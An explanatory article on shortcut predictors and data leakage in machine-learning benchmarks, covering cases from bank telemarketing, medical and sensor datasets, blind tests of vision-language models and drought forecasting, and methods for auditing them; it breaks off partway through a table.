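# Shortcut predictors in benchmarks: how to find proxy variables, remove them and judge what a model has learned

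## What a shortcut predictor is

In machine learning, a shortcut predictor is an input that lets a model score highly on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark is a shared dataset or set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. People usually take a high score as evidence of a skill, such as recognising a disease or planning a path through traffic. A model that relies on a shortcut predictor may lack that skill, and researchers cannot tell this from the score alone.

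### A column that comes too late

*Bank Marketing* (2012), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository that researchers use to test learning methods, holds 45,211 records of telephone sales contacts by a Portuguese bank. The task is to predict whether the client will subscribe to a term deposit, a savings product that locks money away for a fixed period. Most of the 16 inputs describe the client (age, job, housing loan) or the history of earlier campaigns. The input "duration" is the length of the last call in seconds.

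Call length is a strong clue to whether a client will subscribe, because a sale takes time to talk through. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 98.5% of clients whose call lasted less than two minutes did not subscribe, while 48.4% of those who stayed on the line for more than ten minutes did. That is about four times the rate across all records, which was 11.7%.

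The bank, however, wants a model to help it choose whom to call, and it doesn't know how long a call will last until the call is over, when it also knows the client's answer. The dataset's documentation, which R Documentation's help page *bank {nlpred}* reproduces, makes the same point. It advises users to discard the call-length column if they want a realistic predictive model, and to include it only for benchmark purposes.

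The dataset's creators have published scores with and without call duration. The scores are AUROCs, which give the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. *A Data Mining Approach for Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, Cortez and Laureano) reports a model with 29 inputs, including call duration, that scored 0.938 on a randomly chosen third of the records. Duration was its most influential input. *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, Cortez and Rita, 2014) states that models of this kind "cannot be used for prediction". It reports a new model with 22 inputs, excluding the length of the current call, that scored 0.794 on the most recent year of contacts.

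The difference between the two scores can't be attributed to the column alone, because the studies also differ in their other inputs, the years they cover and how they chose the test records. On randomly chosen records, the 2014 model scored 0.929, almost as much as the earlier model with call duration. Its score dropped to 0.794 on newer data, which Moro and colleagues attribute to the change in data and to having tuned the choice of inputs on the older records. Isolating the effect of one column requires retraining the model without it while keeping everything else the same.

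An auditor would also want to follow up one detail in the 2014 study. Moro and colleagues added their inputs group by group. The AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810 over the first six groups, then to 0.927 when they added three fields from the bank's own profile of the client. One of those fields records whether the client holds "aggregated products and services". If the bank updated such a field after a sale, the model would have had a second column with information that came too late for a real prediction, and this one is much less conspicuous than call duration. The increase may also have a harmless explanation.

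Leaving out call duration makes the task look much harder. Seber and Braatz (2026), in *Improving Performance in Classification Tasks with LCEN and the Weighted Focal Differentiable MCC Loss*, excluded it from the 41,188-record version of the data because it can't be known before the call. Using all the remaining inputs, their best model scored 31.4% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true answers and is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions. For the same reason, they dropped the time after a patient's second check-up from a heart failure dataset.

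Keeping a leaky column "for benchmark purposes" can mislead even a reader who cares only about which method is better. People who keep it presumably assume that a leak helps every model equally, but the evidence is against this. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, examined a popular collection of tabular datasets in which earlier researchers had identified three target leaks, and found three more. They compared four kinds of model before and after deleting the leaking columns. The leaks had inflated all the models' scores on every dataset, and removing them often changed the models' ranking.

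Such datasets are not rare. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) found some form of leakage in 11 of 100 tabular benchmark datasets. That count includes datasets with near-duplicate rows or badly chosen test splits, so the share with a give-away column is presumably smaller.

### Terms and measures

The same few terms apply to a bank's spreadsheet, a car's sensors and a hospital's scans.

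| Term | Meaning | In the bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The quantity or label that a model has to predict | Whether the client subscribes |
| Predictor | Any input that the model receives: a column, a sensor, an image, a question text, a past value | Age, job, month, call duration |
| Proxy | A predictor so closely tied to the target, by physics, by calculation or by the way the data came to be recorded, that it nearly gives the target away | Call duration |
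| Intended evidence | The inputs from which the benchmark's designers meant the model to work out the answer | What the bank knows about the client and the economy before it dials |
| Shortcut predictor | A predictor that earns a high score without the ability the benchmark is there to measure | Call duration, if the aim is to choose whom to call |
| State estimation | Inferring a quantity that nobody observes directly from indirect evidence about it | Inferring a client's willingness to save from the client's circumstances |

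A proxy is any variable closely linked to the target. Whether it is also a shortcut predictor depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. For example, a car's current speed is a proxy for its position one second later. A test of steering software can include the speed, because every car has a speedometer and the software should use it. But in a test of whether a model can judge motion from camera images, the speed reading is a shortcut, because the model can use it instead of estimating the car's state from the images.

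Two measures of success recur in the cases that follow. For a numerical target, such as a speed or a temperature, researchers often report R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the model's prediction for it and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. If the speeds in a test set have a variance of 25 and the model's squared errors average 1, R² is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96.

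For yes-or-no targets, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) serves a similar purpose. The curve plots the share of positive cases a model correctly identifies against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for predicting "yes" moves from strict to lax. An area of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to a perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are. In the bank data, a model that always predicted "no" would be right 88.3% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

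Tschalzev and colleagues suggest looking more closely at any dataset on which all models score close to perfect on AUROC or R². This check is easy and useful, but it catches only blatant cases. A score of 0.938 on the bank data, for example, would not raise suspicion because it looks like good performance.

### Why a held-out test set does not catch a shortcut

The best-known case of a shortcut predates machine learning. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his tests of the horse in 1907, varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans did well when both conditions were met and mostly failed otherwise. Pfungst then watched the questioners, including von Osten, and saw that they unknowingly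 bent forward slightly when the tapping began and straightened up at the right count. Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up, using that movement as a shortcut predictor in place of the intended evidence, the sum.

Testing the horse on new sums from the same questioner would never have exposed this. The standard test in machine learning has the same weakness. Researchers split their data at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other. The held-out examples are new to the model, so the test catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it misses a shortcut because the proxy is equally predictive in both parts.

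Let *p* be the proxy, *e* the intended evidence and *y* the target. A random split draws the training and test sets from the same joint distribution P(*p*, *e*, *y*), and the test score estimates a model's average error under P. Suppose that some rule *g* gives *g*(*p*) ≈ *y* almost everywhere under P. A model that computes *g*(*p*) and ignores *e* then has an equally small error on both sets. A model that works out *y* from *e* may get the same score, or a lower one if *e* is noisy. The test score alone can't distinguish the two models. Doing so requires data from a different distribution, in which *g*(*p*) no longer approximates *y*.

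In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon "shortcut learning" and illustrated it with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, so it had learned the position and ignored the shape. At least three rules would have solved the original test: classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", as the researchers put it, and nothing in the training pictures indicated which one it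 was.

The problem is older than its name, which dates from 2020. Geirhos and colleagues list several earlier labels, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". They also argue that collecting more data of the same kind does not solve it. Cows mostly stand on grass, so grass remains a good predictor of "cow" in a larger collection of similar photographs, but a model that relies on it can fail when shown a cow on a beach.

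Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. This definition fits the cow example better than the bank data. Long calls will presumably go with sales next year and at other banks too, so a model that uses call duration would probably still score high on fresh data from another year. Call duration is a problem because it does not exist yet when the bank needs the prediction, and testing only for failure on new data would miss this.

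### Three questions behind one score

People often use a single benchmark score to answer three separate questions: whether a model can predict the target from these inputs at all, whether the model will work where people intend to use it, and whether it has inferred the state of the world from the intended evidence.

The bank model with call duration has an AUROC of 0.938, so the answer to the first question is clearly yes. The answer to the second is no, because the column is not available. The third remains open, because a model could have reached that score by learning a great deal about clients or by learning mainly about the length of calls.

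A model can predict its target well without learning much about it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about pneumonia and instead recognised the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. The token is hardly a proxy, as it doesn't reflect the state of the individual patient's lungs. But each hospital has its own rate of pneumonia, so recognising the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction. The model might even have kept working in the hospitals that supplied the scans, as long as their rates held steady.

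For the car's speed reading, the first two answers may both be yes, since the reading predicts the path and will be available on the road. Only the third answer is in doubt, and whether that matters depends on the claim someone wants to base on the score. If the planner relies on the speed reading, the score can still support the claim that it follows the recorded route closely, but not the claim that it understands the scene in front of it. An audit therefore has to start from the claim being made.

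Evaluators first sort the inputs by how each one comes to predict the target, and measure how well any suspected proxy predicts it alone. They then remove the proxy and test the model on cases where proxy and target disagree, or at a time before the proxy exists. If someone has measured the true state, they compare the model's estimate with it. Finally, they interpret the results and decide whether to drop the proxy, keep it or change the benchmark.

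## Sorting the inputs by how they predict the target

An evaluator can sort the inputs on paper, before training any model. The first step is to write out in full the claim that the score is meant to support. "The model detects kidney disease" is too vague to check. A better version is "The model picks out people with early kidney disease from their age, blood pressure and medical history, before anyone has tested their blood". This version specifies what evidence the model uses and when it makes the prediction, as well as what it predicts.

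The evaluator then works out how each input carries information about the target. This means finding out who or what produced the value, when, and what information about the answer was already available to them. The code that produced the labels often shows this, and someone who helped collect the data can also explain it. Column names are rarely enough.

| How the input predicts the target | Example | What to check |
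|---|---|---|
| Someone calculated the target from the input | Blood creatinine, when the label "kidney disease" comes from a creatinine threshold | The definition of the label |
| The input is a consequence of the target | Dialysis sessions, when the task is to predict kidney disease | Dates, and what triggered the event |
| The input is an earlier value of the target | Yesterday's river level, when the task is to predict today's | How fast the target changes |
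| The input records another person's judgement of the target | A doctor's order for a test, when the task is to foresee the disease | Who entered the value, and what they suspected |
| The input predicts the target through an accident of data collection | A hospital's watermark on an X-ray | How the files came together |
| The input is intended evidence | Cloudy patches in the lungs on the same X-ray | The benchmark's stated purpose |

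An input in one of the first five rows may be a shortcut, but it isn't necessarily one. Cloudy lungs are a consequence of an infection and dialysis is a consequence of kidney disease, just as most symptoms are consequences of the disease they point to. But a doctor starts dialysis after finding out that the kidneys have failed. If an input is a consequence of the target, the evaluator therefore has to check whether it occurs before the moment of prediction and whether someone had to know the target's value to cause it.

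An input can also predict the target in more than one way. Last year's creatinine reading is an earlier value of the quantity on which this year's diagnosis is based, and it may also be why a doctor ordered further tests. It is safest to note every way and judge the input by the one that reveals the most about the target.

### Leakage and the legitimacy test

Leakage is information in the data that would not be available, or legitimate to use, when people apply the model in practice. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Rosset, Perlich and colleagues won two competitions in 2008, one on breast cancer and one on pneumonia, and leakage is the first topic they discuss in *Medical Data Mining*, their paper on the lessons they drew.

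Under the definition, an input must be available at the moment of prediction, and the model must be allowed to use it. Call duration in the bank data fails the first condition. The IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, which Kaufman and colleagues list among the controversies that prompted their work, shows why the second is needed. The task was to predict links in an anonymised social network, and the winners did so partly by working out who the users were. They were able to get that information, but it doesn't help predict friendships that don't exist yet.

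Leakage can enter through a dataset's rows as well as its columns, for instance when the training data contains copies of test records. Kaufman and colleagues recommend controlling which data are legitimate for each prediction, then keeping learning and predicting strictly separate. They also present ways to detect leakage when the modeller had no control over how the data were produced, as is usual when auditing a public benchmark.

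The legitimacy test takes knowledge of the field, so no program can run it unaided. A learning algorithm treats a display overlaid on a camera image as more pixels. In an example from DataEval's software documentation page *Data Leakage*, a model learns to read that display instead of recognising the object in view.

### Why legitimacy is not enough

An input can pass both parts of the test and still leave the claim unsupported, as a car's speed reading does when the claim is about judging motion from images. Yesterday's water level is also a legitimate input to a river forecast, but a model can forecast a slow river well by mostly repeating it. The forecasting score is therefore no evidence for a claim about state estimation, such as that the model can use rainfall and soil moisture to estimate the level of a river that has no gauge.

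A second question therefore belongs beside the legitimacy test: could a model without the claimed ability earn this score by using this input? If someone calculated the target from the input, the answer is plainly yes. With *p*, *e* and *y* again standing for the proxy, the intended evidence and the target, *y* = *f*(*p*) implies

P(*y* | *p*, *e*) = P(*y* | *p*)

Once a model has *p*, the evidence *e* adds nothing to its prediction of the target. With a close proxy, this holds only approximately, and *e* can help only with the small errors that *p* leaves.

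### The causal account of shortcut features

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) traces routes more formally, using causal diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two variables tend to be associated if an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path normally leaves it open unless the analyst holds that variable fixed. The exception is a variable at which two arrows meet head to head, which blocks the path unless the analyst holds it, or one of its effects, fixed.

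This gives three kinds of input. A non-shortcut feature has open paths to the target, and all of them exist in the training data and wherever people will use the model. A shortcut feature has at least one open path that exists in the training data but not everywhere people will use the model. An irrelevant feature has no open path to the target.

Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. One causal path runs from infection to clouded lungs. The other runs from infection to the watermark on the X-ray, because infection influences which hospital admits the patient and each hospital prints its own watermark. At a fifth hospital that has no watermark, only the first path remains, so lung opacity is a non-shortcut feature and the watermark is a shortcut. The direction of the arrows doesn't distinguish the two inputs, because both are consequences of the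 target. In other diagrams by Bellamy and colleagues, the shortcut feature shares a common cause with the target, or is itself a cause of the target, but only in the training data.

As Geirhos and colleagues also argued, more data of the same kind would not stop a model from using shortcuts. It would help the model ignore irrelevant features, but the model would still rely on both the shortcuts and the intended features, and only causal knowledge can tell those apart. They suggest removing the shortcut before training, here by cropping out the watermarks. They concede that this isn't always possible, because scanners from different manufacturers leave traces in X-rays that people can't see.

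Bellamy and colleagues call their classification qualitative because they give no measure of when a path counts as conserved. A bigger limitation for an audit of abilities is that their account, like the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, covers only whether a model will keep working elsewhere. If every hospital defines kidney disease by the same creatinine threshold, creatinine is a non-shortcut feature, no matter how much it reveals about the diagnosis. Training methods designed to find stable relationships would presumably have the same limitation. For example, invariant risk minimization, which Bellamy and colleagues discuss, keeps the worst error across several settings low so that the model drops features whose meaning changes. That objective would not push the model to drop a proxy that works in all of them.

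### Kidney disease: a label made from three measurements

Research on chronic kidney disease provides an example of the first row of the sorting list. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviews 19 studies. It treats three measurements as defining the disease: creatinine, a waste product in the blood; the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter; and the protein albumin in the urine. By its count, 15 of the 19 studies gave the model at least one measurement of this kind.

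Hossain and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leakage. Direct leakage means that a defining measurement is among the inputs. Proxy leakage means that an input closely tracks a defining measurement, as blood urea does. Temporal leakage covers anything recorded after the outcome, such as dialysis or drugs prescribed after the diagnosis. They found no temporal leakage, but most datasets had no timestamps, so they could not properly check.

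They also trained each of four models with different degrees of leakage. Without leakage, accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 97.5%. With proxies among the inputs, all four reached 97.5%, and with the defining measurements they scored between 98.75% and 100%.

These differences are small in absolute terms. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1.25 percentage points, which is consistent with a test set of 80 patients, a fifth of the 400 in the public dataset that eight of the reviewed studies used. If so, adding the defining measurements corrected between one and six diagnoses per model. The scores had little room to rise, since the AUROC was already at least 0.985 without leakage.

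Such a high starting point may mean that the disease is easy to recognise in these patients, or that the supposedly clean inputs still contain proxies. Checking one correlation at a time could easily miss them. In the public dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that individual inputs often correlate only moderately with the defining measurements, at about 0.5 to 0.6, while urea, haemoglobin and the share of red cells in the blood together reflect the same failing kidneys. They therefore count such a group as proxy leakage even when no single input reaches their correlation threshold of 0.85. That threshold corresponds to less redundancy than they suggest. They equate it with a variance inflation factor (a measure of redundancy) of 6.7, but their formula, 1/(1 − r²), gives 3.6.

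The review's main comparison shows a much larger difference. Studies with high leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, against 80.2% for those with low leakage. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, which compared the same models with different amounts of leakage and found gains of 1.25 to 7.5 points. The low group had only five studies, and one of them did use a defining measurement, the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine. All eight studies on the 400-patient dataset were in the high group, so the 15-point gap mixes the effect of leakage with differences between datasets and patients.

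### Water quality: no evidence left

Without the defining measurements, a model of the kidney data could still use other inputs to predict the target. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, describe a dataset with no other useful inputs. It combines recordings from a small sensor station with a simulated water network, and the researchers audited their own first release. The task was to sort each record into one of three water-quality classes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, achieved a macro-F1 of 0.996 out of a maximum of 1. Macro-F1 is the average across classes of a score that penalises both misses and false alarms.

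The label came from a threshold rule over eight columns, all of which were among the 28 inputs. The other 20 inputs were altered copies of four of those eight, for instance with a little noise added. A single decision tree, which is also a series of threshold tests, recovered the label from the eight columns with an accuracy of 0.9947. When Neji and colleagues dropped the 20 copies, the forest's score fell only slightly, from 0.9961 to 0.9870. When they also dropped the eight columns that defined the label, no sensor inputs were left to train on.

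Reading the labelling rule and sorting the inputs on paper would have given the same result. All 28 inputs belong in the first row of the list, either directly or as copies, and the row for intended evidence is empty.

The benchmark also compared methods unfairly. Tree-based models scored above 0.99, while logistic regression, which draws a boundary from a weighted sum of the inputs, scored 0.80. Neji and colleagues attribute the ranking to how well each model can represent thresholds, since a weighted sum can't reproduce a set of steps.

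In their tests on the current release, the forest scored 0.976 on the old label when they split the records at random, but only 0.341 when it trained on earlier records and predicted later ones. A model that had learned the rule should have done well on the later records too. Perhaps the forest had learned which readings went with which class in the earlier records, and the later readings fell outside that range. A near-perfect score doesn't prove that a model has learned the calculation, even when someone has calculated the target from the inputs.

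The researchers then built a new quality label, using only properties of the water and fixed regulatory thresholds. All 20,795 records it covered came out as "Very Good", so there was nothing to predict. They replaced the task with recognising simulated attacks on the sensors, where the label comes from the program that generated the attacks. On a chronological split, no model did better than answering "normal" every time. This result is far from the earlier 0.996, but the test period contained only one type of attack, so it doesn't show how well the models detect attacks in general.

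### Which kinds of leakage inflate scores most

Two studies from 2026 measured several kinds of leakage side by side. Roth (2026, *Which Leakage Types Matter?*) ran 29 experiments on a collection of 2,047 datasets, and Sharma (2026, *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*) made 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Both scored a correct procedure and a deliberately faulty one on the same data and calculated the difference in AUROC. The table gives the average differences in points, where one point is 0.01 AUROC.

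| Fault in the procedure | Roth's collection | Sharma's eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs with statistics from all rows, test rows included | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Replacing a category by its average target over all rows (target encoding) | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Choosing inputs with the help of the test labels | +0.1, or +1.8 with many inputs per row | +1.9 |
| Training on copies of test rows | +1.3 to +2.6 in flexible models | +1.5 |
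| Picking the best of ten models by test score | +4.0 | Not tested |
| Splitting at random where the data change over time | +2.3 | Not tested |
| Leaving a proxy among the inputs | Not tested | Not tested |

The two studies' results agree well where they overlap. Letting test labels or test rows into training raised the score, while rescaling, which textbooks routinely warn about, made practically no difference. Copied rows produced the largest single effects in Roth's main comparison, up to 7.3 points in the most extreme setting. But he considers picking models by their test score a more pressing problem, because it inflated results on 92% of the datasets. Part of that gain is real, however, because his correct procedure chose a model at random and some models are better than others. He estimates that this part accounts for most of the gain in datasets of 5,000 rows or more.

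The effects also vary a good deal around these averages. In Sharma's experiments, copied rows added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. Target encoding added 5.87 points when a category had about two rows and 0.61 when it had fifty, because each row's own label makes up much of the category's average when there are so few rows.

Neither study covers proxies. Sharma excludes inputs that stand in for the label and measurements taken after the outcome, and Roth excludes leakage that takes domain knowledge to recognise. Their design could not have measured the effect of proxies anyway, because a proxy column is present in both the correct and the faulty run. It raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference between them. It can also hide other faults by pushing the correct score close to the maximum. On a wine dataset where the correct procedure averaged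 an AUROC of 0.997, Sharma found that target encoding added only 0.01 points.

An auditor who treated either ranking as a complete list of priorities would inspect the code but not the columns. The auditor has to run an experiment on the suspected column to find out how much a proxy contributes.

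## Scoring the suspected proxy on its own

The simplest experiment of this kind is a proxy-only baseline, a model that receives the suspected proxy and none of the intended evidence. If it scores about as well as the full model, the benchmark score is no evidence that the full model can work out the answer from the intended evidence. The test requires only the data, so an auditor can check a published result even if the model was never released.

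The inputs to keep depend on which shortcut is suspected. For the bank data, an auditor would train a model on call duration alone. Ego-MLP, a driving baseline, is similarly narrow and plans a car's path from the car's own motion, without camera images. With image benchmarks, nobody knows in advance which words give an answer away, so researchers usually remove the image and keep everything else, including the question and the answer options. This broad design can expose a shortcut nobody thought of, but a high score doesn't show which input was responsible.

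The learner has to be flexible enough to use the proxy. On the water-quality data of Neji and colleagues, an auditor who had tried only logistic regression would have underestimated how well the inputs predict the target. A proxy-only score is therefore a lower bound, because a stronger learner might score higher on the same input. The score also has to come from held-out examples.

A proxy-only score means little without other scores to compare it with. The lowest bar is chance, or the score for always giving the most common answer if that is higher. The full model's score sets the upper end. The share of the full model's success that the proxy alone can reproduce is then

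share = (S_proxy − S_chance) / (S_full − S_chance)

Suppose that on a test with four options per question, the full model gets 75% right and the proxy-only model gets 60%. The proxy-only model then achieves (60 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 70%, of the full model's accuracy above chance. Ideally, both models use the same learner and training data. If the auditor has only the best published score, the comparison is less controlled, but a proxy-only model that beats that score still shows that the score could be reached without the intended evidence.

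### A blind model trained on the test questions

Researchers call a test of an image benchmark "blind" when the model gets the question but not the image. The test is usually run on an existing model, so it can miss patterns that a model would find if it were trained on similar questions. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor scenes, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. A model that has never seen the answers has no particular reason to guess 2, but it would soon learn to if trained on similar questions. CV-Bench, another test of visual skill, has questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, while bookcases are never the closer object in their 42 questions.

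To find such patterns, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training the blind model on the benchmark itself. The title is deliberately provocative. They mean an audit before release, and nobody should train a model for actual use this way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a fairly small open model.
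3. Score the model on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has been held out once, so that each question has a score from a model that never trained on it.
5. Subtract the blind score of the same language model without this training (its "zero-shot" score).

The subtraction separates what the language model already knew from what it learned from regularities in the test. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions on one data-centre GPU.

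| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. Both benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates, which makes regularities likely. MMStar is a control because its makers selected questions that require the image. The untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, about the same as on MMStar, so the usual blind test would have made the two look equally sound. Training raised the model's score by 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but by only 5.4 on MMStar.

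The size of a gain depends on details of the procedure. On CV-Bench, it varied between about 13 and 18 points from run to run. A random split can also let the model learn from one question about a scene and answer another about the same scene. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part of the split, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, to 17.0 points.

Leakage can affect an audit too. Brown and colleagues also built a quicker version, a random forest that uses hand-made features such as the average size of each kind of object. They excluded some candidate features that used the held-out question's own answer. To check for this, they suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out part and confirming that no feature value changes.

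Comparing the proxy with a full model doesn't require training on test answers. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates, using other scenes, and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The 20.4-point gain with video shouldn't all be read as better spatial understanding, because the score without video rose by 18.8 points.

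On MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions with images, the blind model learned practically nothing from training. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute its score mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

### How much recent models answer without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It ran six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological, with and without images, and didn't tell the models when the images were missing. The models often described the absent image in detail and reasoned from it. Without images, they kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

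These percentages overstate the problem, because they divide one accuracy by the other without subtracting chance. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, consists of yes-no questions, so a model that gets 75% right with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep two thirds of its accuracy. For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images, which allows a fairer calculation. The table gives the percentage correct without images, then with them.

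| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

After subtracting chance, the blind models reproduced between a quarter and just under two thirds of the full scores. That is still a lot for tests of visual understanding, especially since MMMU-Pro's makers built it from MMMU by removing questions that text-only models could answer. But the results don't support the paper's statement that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by images in every case. For Gemini-3-Pro, images added 36.7 points to a blind score of 32.1 on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to a blind score of 37.9 on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini-3-Pro had the best scores with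 images and the worst without, so a model can score high with images without having a high blind score.

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, on 100,000 questions from the training set of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. The model is tiny by current standards and was given no X-rays. On the held-out test set, it beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen-2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to include the test questions.

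This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the radiologists or the large models, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, and the large models presumably hadn't trained on them this way either. Training a second model on the same questions with the images included would be a fairer way to measure what the X-rays contribute.

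The wording of a blind test also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues reran GPT-5.1 with an added sentence stating that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher without the added sentence in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. They suggest that a model responding as if an image were present uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they say they haven't identified the mechanism. An auditor can run both prompts and report the higher score, since a proxy-only score is a lower bound anyway.

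Other audits also found that models could answer many visual questions without the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images and collected eight answers per model to each question. The average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. On 40.7% of all questions, the average exceeded their limit of 80% for yes-no questions and 50% for the rest. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI Team (2026) found that models could answer over 70% of VQA-v2, an older benchmark of questions about photographs, without the photographs.

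Averaging over many answers, as Yuan and colleagues did, guards against a trap in such counts. If an auditor instead called a question "blindly solvable" as soon as one of M models got it right, pure guessing among N options would produce a share of

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

as the DatologyAI Team points out. With four options and five models, that is 76%.

Blind scores can also be very low. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark about things that people infer from an image or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Models write free answers, and another model checks them against a list of required points. The best model, GPT-6-astra, passed 53.6% of the tasks with the images or videos and 6.6% without. Only 4 of the 522 tasks were passed blind on all three attempts. The blind passes were concentrated in questions with two possible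 answers, where a guess has one chance in eight of being right three times running. Guo and colleagues didn't train a blind model on the tasks, so patterns like those in VSI-Bench could in principle remain. But they are less likely here than in questions generated from templates, because people wrote these questions one by one.

### Forecasting from the last value or the calendar

Persistence, the forecast that the next value will equal the last one observed, is a proxy-only baseline that needs no training. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence* (Ahnaf and Sarkar, 2026) compared five models with it on droughts in Bangladesh. The models predicted a drought index one to three months ahead and were tested on 2019 to 2024. The index adds up rainfall minus potential evaporation over the past 3, 6 or 12 months and compares the total with what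 is normal for the time of year.

Adding up months in this way makes the index easy to predict. Two consecutive values of a *k*-month index share *k* − 1 of their months. If the monthly amounts were independent and equally variable, the correlation between consecutive values would be

ρ = (k − 1)/k

This gives 0.67, 0.83 and 0.92 for windows of 3, 6 and 12 months. Ahnaf and Sarkar measured 0.64, 0.80 and 0.93, so most of the correlation between consecutive index values comes from the overlap in the calculation and would exist even if each month's weather were independent of the last. On the sorting list, the previous value is both an earlier value of the target and a large part of the sum used to calculate it.

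The next table shows the forecasts one month ahead. R² here is the measure defined earlier, which hydrologists call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

| Window | Correlation, five models | Correlation, persistence | R², best model | R², persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.706–0.772 | 0.657 | 0.595 | 0.315 |
| 6 months | 0.797–0.854 | 0.781 | 0.717 | 0.565 |
| 12 months | 0.926–0.938 | 0.925 | 0.872 | 0.850 |

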